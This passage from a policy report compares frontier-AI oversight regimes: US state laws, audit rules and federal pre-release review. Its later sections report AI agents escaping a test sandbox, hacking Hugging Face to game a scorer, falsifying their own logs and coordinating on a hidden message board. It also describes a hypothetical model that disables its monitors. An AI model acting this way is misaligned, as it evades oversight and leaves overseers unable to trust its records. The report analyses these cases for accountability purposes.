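| Who chooses the assessor? | The company, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | The company for its own assessment, the regulator for official tests | The company, which can assess itself |
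| Who pays? | Not settled for outside evaluators; public money for the AI Office | The company for its own assessment, the state for official tests | The company |
| What may the assessor see? | A version with few safeguards; for the AI Office, source code too | The service, and on inspection the training data and algorithms | What the company submits, and more if the ministry investigates |
| Who reads the findings? | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | The regulator; the public sees a list of accepted services | The ministry |
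| Who can compel a correction? | The Commission, by order, recall or fine | The regulator, by refusing a filing or suspending a service | The ministry, by order and a small fine |

On the last question alone, China is strongest, because it is the only one of the three where a service normally waits for an official answer before launch. The company does not control the regulator, and the regulator can make it change its product. But the regulator answers to the government and the Communist Party, and it checks, among other things, whether a model protects them from criticism. Outside evaluators have no protected right to publish findings that the regulator would prefer to keep quiet. If officials accepted a dangerous model because the country needed it to compete, the public would be unlikely to find out.

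The AI Office is not fully independent of government either. It is part of the Commission, which wants Europe to build and use more AI, and its lead scientific adviser works on "innovation and adoption" as well as testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). South Korea's science ministry also both promotes and oversees AI, under a law mainly about promoting the industry.

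Unlike in China, outsiders can challenge the EU's regulator. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted some providers from the Act's duty to record how much energy their models use. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had told the member that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to change its position, but the Commission must answer her questions.

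## State laws and the first audit requirement, 2024 to 2026

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so the lasting legal duties of American frontier developers come from the states. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York proposed audits too, but neither state enacted the requirement.

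### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that California's legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

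The auditor would have checked whether the developer was obeying the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent such disasters, so a developer could have fully followed its own safety plan and still failed the audit. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

The companies argued about SB 1047 in public letters. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it objected to a proposed new regulator. Wiener dropped the regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill the same week, arguing that it could drive talent out of California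 and that the federal government should handle frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it.

The audit clause survived the August amendments, but Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was to the bill's coverage, not to audits. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models in risky settings and could give the public a false sense of security.

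### The working group and SB 53

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a group on frontier AI policy. None of them worked for a frontier developer, although Li had co-founded an AI startup and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released its final report in June.

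The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that states protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess the risks. It also favoured legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It did not endorse any particular bill.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew heavily on the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its formal sponsors, the outside groups that backed it from the start. A summer 2025 version would have required annual audits from 2030. Amendments in early September removed that requirement, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to accept compliance with federal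 or European arrangements in place of separate state rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 retains only a duty to disclose outside assessment. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer's report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none could comply by saying so.

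The law has more force when a company breaks its own commitments. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the attorney general first has to learn of the violation, and without an auditor the evidence will probably have to come from the company or its staff.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that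 it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer like William Saunders, who told the Senate about weak security at OpenAI, might not qualify, depending on his duties. If he didn't, he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

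### New York's rewrite

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with four main requirements, including an outside review of the developer's safety plan. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the legislature removed that requirement and the whistleblower protections before passing the bill in June 2025. It also mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits.

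The bill was still stricter than SB 53. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that it banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could seek up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

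Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the bill. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her redraft replaced the original text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, at a time when the technology industry was lobbying intensely in the states. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

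The formal deal was between the governor and the legislature, so a company's influence is harder to trace here than in the letters on SB 1047. The outcome suited developers. The amended law dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the express power to seek a court order, and it cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also narrowed the definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights could originally count if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, but the amended law, like California's, counts a theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

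New York kept or added a few provisions that California lacks. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and demand further reports. These powers could matter more than the rest of the law if the office uses them, though requiring developers to hire auditors would go well beyond requiring reports.

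### How the Illinois audit works

The audit clause finally became law in Illinois. State representative Daniel Didech had included audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also dealt with chatbots and children. In May 2026 he and state senator Mary Edly-Allen, both Democrats, took SB 315, a frontier AI bill, through the legislature. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

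The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days to comply. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not tie the payment to the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

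The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, any material departures from the rules and the reasons for them, and the strength of its internal controls. The report must also describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest.

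Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The audit clause gives officials no clear right to see the redacted text, even if they suspect it hides an embarrassing finding.

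The auditor cannot order a change or delay a release, but a bad report would give the attorney general documented evidence that a company had broken its own framework. Skipping the audit is also an offence.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told WTOP that a company could pass the audit by following its own framework and still release a model that was too risky. In Illinois the developer largely writes the standard that auditors apply, whereas auditors under SB 1047 would also have applied a legal standard of reasonable care.

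### TechNet's objection and the companies' support

Ninia Linero, a representative of TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. She told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would be asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certification or clear regulatory limits. Edly-Allen filed two further amendments that day and the next, but the audit requirement stayed.

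At the signing, the sponsors defended the law in general terms. Edly-Allen said Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress. Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made trustworthy by building safeguards. This is a reasonable case for regulating AI, but it gives an auditor no method for judging a safety framework.

The Act partly answers TechNet. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to assess whether the company complied with its duties, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. But auditing standards written for company accounts offer little help in judging whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was good enough. SB 1047 would have dealt with this by having a state agency write the rules, but Illinois has no equivalent.

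Developers can reduce the problem by setting a clear threshold in their frameworks and naming the tests they will run, which an auditor can check with little guesswork. If a framework only promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor and the developer could disagree about what that means. Wisor's preferred next step is to have outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release, which would require far more of the judgment that worries TechNet.

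OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government had the resources, expertise and institutions to lead best. But she thought Illinois, California and New York could develop matching rules that would set a "de facto national direction of travel". The three states have about 20 percent of the US population and, by legislators' estimate, about 40 percent of the country's AI market. With no federal law expected soon, similar laws in those states were the closest OpenAI could get to the single set of rules it wanted.

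Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. When it endorsed SB 53 the year before, it had said that it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them, and the same reasoning fits Illinois. Both companies were also already publishing safety frameworks and working with outside evaluators, so the law would probably require bigger changes from rivals that did less.

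That is a commercial motive, but SB 315 is a poor example of the capture Stigler described. The audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small newcomers out. OpenAI's position had also changed less than it might seem. The bill it opposed in 2024 could have held a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care, whereas SB 315 requires audits but does not impose that duty.

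### The three laws side by side

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

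| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Audit duty | None | None | Annual, by an outside auditor |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
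| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; the financial services office can also fine companies that fail to register | Attorney general; the emergency management agency can also fine companies that fail to register |
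| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Press accounts contradict the statutes on several of these points. WTOP gave the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion and reported that the whole law takes effect in 2028. A table in the National Law Review also lists 2028 as the start date for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the Act sets no later date for either, so they begin with the rest of the law in 2027. According to the same table, the state receives the full audit reports, but the Act requires only a redacted copy.

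WTOP also reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough, and eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the bill's requirements. Neither the text the legislature passed in June 2025 nor the amended law requires an audit. The mistake probably comes from the bill's earlier draft.

### An incident on a Monday morning

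Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer with $2 billion in revenue finds that one of its frontier models has been switching off the software that monitors it and writing false entries in the logs. The model did this during ordinary internal work, not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and nobody has been hurt. The company concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident in all three states.

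| Due by | State | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Tuesday 16 March | California | The Office of Emergency Services |

One short document would probably satisfy all three. It would give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it in plain words and state whether it involved internal use of the model. If the company found that the model's behaviour put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding out.

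In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which may be before its managers hear of it. If its engineers had that evidence on Friday morning but managers first heard of the problem on Monday, both reports would still be due that Monday.

The company has more room for judgment over whether to report. If it decides that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it does not have to report it. The California and Illinois laws protect an employee in a safety role who disagrees and goes to the state's attorney general. New York's act does not include this protection.

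The incident rules do not require the company to switch the model off or tell its customers. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised totals in annual state reports. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to file the same incident reports, but only large developers face penalties for not filing them.

### The fight over preemption

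While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to block them through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models and systems. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace those laws.

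Supporters in the Senate shortened the moratorium to five years to win votes, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it once he had lost.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump publicly supported the idea. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left it out in early December.

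Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also called for a proposal to Congress to set a single national standard. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law.

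Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, though in the weaker form she had already negotiated, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. The federal threat may have made California's wording more attractive to Hochul, because two matching laws are harder to attack as a patchwork of state laws, but the lobbying in New York could also explain her choice.

By the time Pritzker signed SB 315, a bipartisan House draft published in June 2026 had revived preemption in a narrower, three-year form. The Illinois Act anticipates a different kind of federal law. It lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, provided that those rules include independent audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's. This provision would preserve the audit requirement only if Congress did not preempt the state law.

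## Federal review of models before release, 2025 to 2026

Through 2025 the Trump administration fought state AI laws without offering federal safety rules in their place. By the end of June 2026 it had asked developers to hand over their most capable models before release, and had made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using. This change was mostly a response to the hacking capabilities of one model, Anthropic's Mythos.

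### CAISI before Mythos

The government's main tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and that some frontier companies had no agreement.

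CAISI was also small, and its leadership was unstable. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

### What Mythos changed

When Anthropic announced Mythos that same April, it gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, but the White House refused, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic complied, although thezvi doubted that the government had any legal authority over the decision.

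A tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Attackers can exploit a flaw immediately, but defenders such as hospitals and banks need time to install patches. After Mythos, even officials who cared little about other AI risks had a security reason to care about when a model was released.

Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some officials also wanted the government to get new models first, without blocking their commercial release. Such access would let agencies use a model as well as check it.

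Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the future of AI would be won "by building", not through safety concerns. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. By early May 2026 White House staff had briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for reviewing models before release, though one official dismissed talk of an executive order as "speculation". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper.

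### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House withdrew the order after Sacks, who had already left his post, urged the president to reconsider. The draft reportedly asked for 90 days of early access. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, asks for no more than 30 days.

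The White House edited the order to meet industry concerns, according to reports cited by the law firm Pillsbury. The shorter wait helped companies that release new models every few months. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, includes the view that Sacks had only delayed "practically the same document". The government would still decide which models were covered, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

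The White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models and said that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order's aims but wanted Congress to make testing mandatory through his bill with Richard Blumenthal.

### How the order works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a four-step process.

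1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
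4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, though press and law firm summaries often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model can stay with the partners before the public gets it, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

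The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at finding software flaws would not cross the threshold. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. But the clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

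### Which releases the government touched

| Model | What the government did | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Refused to let Anthropic widen access | Informal refusal | Anthropic complied |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Barred access by foreign nationals | Export controls | Restored in stages from late June |
| GPT-5.6, June | Asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners | Request | Clearance for broad release on 8 July |
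| GPT-6 Astra, by September | Reviewed the model before release | Voluntary framework | Released |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Asked for no sharing with Britain before US tests | Request | British access returned after 17 days |

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that made it suitable for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States, from using either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon, itself an AI developer, had told the government about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

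The government first let about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

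Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which lists the company's promises to address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". So when the voluntary framework arrived in August, Anthropic had already promised to cooperate on later releases.

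On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to reporting quoted by thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI launched a limited preview the next day and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

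Altman was more positive in September, when he called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive" (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). He told Axios that the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*).

Two later delays were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission (The Korea Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). In November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on safeguards, and Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

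### The August framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

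On 4 August officials showed the final text to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that those companies were essentially relying on memory. Outsiders' information comes from people who attended the meetings.

Attendees told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes sense because later training and safeguards can change what a model does.

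The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told the companies they were considering including open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption changes little for Chinese models. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explained that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. But the exemption is a serious gap for American models, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

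### Whether review amounts to licensing

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) said that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Critics on the left and right had reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had made approval mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only, because any company that refused a request would remember what had happened to Anthropic.

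This description fits June and July well. Lutnick used the word "approve", and OpenAI gave up a planned public launch at the government's request. The evidence since August is thinner. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, but no published account shows that it needed permission to release the model. A developer with a closed model that is very good at hacking would be rash to launch without asking, but that doesn't establish that the government approves every frontier release.

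Developers also face less overt pressure to take part in federal review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts.

Anthropic's treatment raised suspicions that the government was taking revenge. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's experience two weeks after the export controls suggests that Anthropic was not simply a political target. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies alike.

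### Who controls the review

Officials set the standard after three of the companies it covers commented privately. The consultation was again closed, and the public could read less of the result than of the 2023 pledges, which were published in full. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs, which were not included in the briefing, worried that "government-approved" closed models would gain an advantage. Their fear resembles Stigler's account of regulatory capture, although the large companies did not get everything they wanted either.

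The government, not the developer, chooses the assessor, and taxpayers pay for the review, which protects reviewers from commercial pressure but not from political pressure. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

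The government is also a customer for the models it reviews. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills has good reason to test them thoroughly, but it may care less about faults that matter mainly to ordinary users.

Reviewers work with the model itself, but the terms of their access are secret, so it is unclear whether they can see training records or a version without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may face probing questions about a model's design and training data.

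The order gives no one the power to make a company fix a problem with its model. Export controls can force a fix indirectly, as Anthropic found, but they only restrict who may use a model, so the fix itself has to be negotiated.

### What secrecy costs

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings or even say that a review took place. CAISI has also stopped issuing public reports. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly ordered the halt within days of the signing, and Congress began asking about it in August. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished as of mid-October.

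The public therefore cannot tell whether reviewers found a danger and missed its importance, or held back a safe model without good reason. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning in June, with no published rule on when it would return. Developers have no known way to appeal. Roughly 100 organisations gained early access to Mythos 5 under criteria that nobody outside the process has seen.

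Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. She proposes three measures that would not require officials to reveal their test questions: a fixed time limit after which a company may release its model unless officials invoke a specific legal power, written reasons for each decision, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

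## The 2026 incidents and the hearings that followed

The 2026 federal review applies to models that a company plans to release. In July, OpenAI lost control of models during an internal test. A research prototype that the company never planned to release carried out most of the attack that followed. The incident led to Senate inquiries, a hearing on "rogue AI" and new demands for mandatory audits.

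### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI gave AI agents a set of difficult security problems in a closed environment to measure how well its models could hack, without the safeguards it puts on public products. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models that included the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026). The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July, the day the main part of the attack began, though the public version has the safeguards that the test left out.

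Some of the agents' tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that the agents behaved worst when they had an impossible task and a large budget of time and computing power, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source of the attack.

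| Date | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also got into four accounts at other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account with evidence from its own systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had shared a hidden message board, and the trouble dated back to May |
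| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page report on the agents' behaviour |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of two US government agencies |

Other companies lost control of models that summer. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models left their test environments and sometimes hacked other organisations. In Anthropic's case, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Claude took login details from an unrelated security firm and used them to reach other systems.

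### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. METR took no payment for the work, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The researchers counted more than 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

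METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's first account, from July, which said that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. The two groups found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR assessed contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Falsifying records is more worrying than cheating on a test because companies rely on such records to check what their agents have done.

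OpenAI decided how much the investigators could examine. It asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, although the agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not review OpenAI's internal inquiry or establish when its staff first knew of the problem. They could not run queries on the prototype, which was involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, according to Senator Josh Hawley, who also complained that OpenAI had redacted many details about it. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

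### Congress asks for records

The first contacts after the incident followed the pattern of 2023. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, in the last week of July.

That week the Senate Commerce Committee discussed the incident at a public hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy work at Vanderbilt University, agreed that testing before release was a job for the government, which already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts.

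Both rejected self-certification, in which a company vouches for its own model. Ramzanali said that people don't accept "paperwork" as the response to massive safety and national security concerns in any other field, according to EIN Presswire's copy of Cantwell's release. Boeing's self-certification of the 737 MAX is an exception, but it supports his conclusion.

On 31 July Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the security of its test environments and asked for documents. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated the same day, campaigners asked Congress to open an investigation.

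Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August, and the company replied a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI provided some of what he requested, but Casar called the response "insufficient" and wrote that the company had failed to release the logs. He rejected the METR and Redwood report as a substitute because OpenAI had chosen the investigators and supervised their access.

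### Warnings from staff

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* quotes him as saying the leading companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

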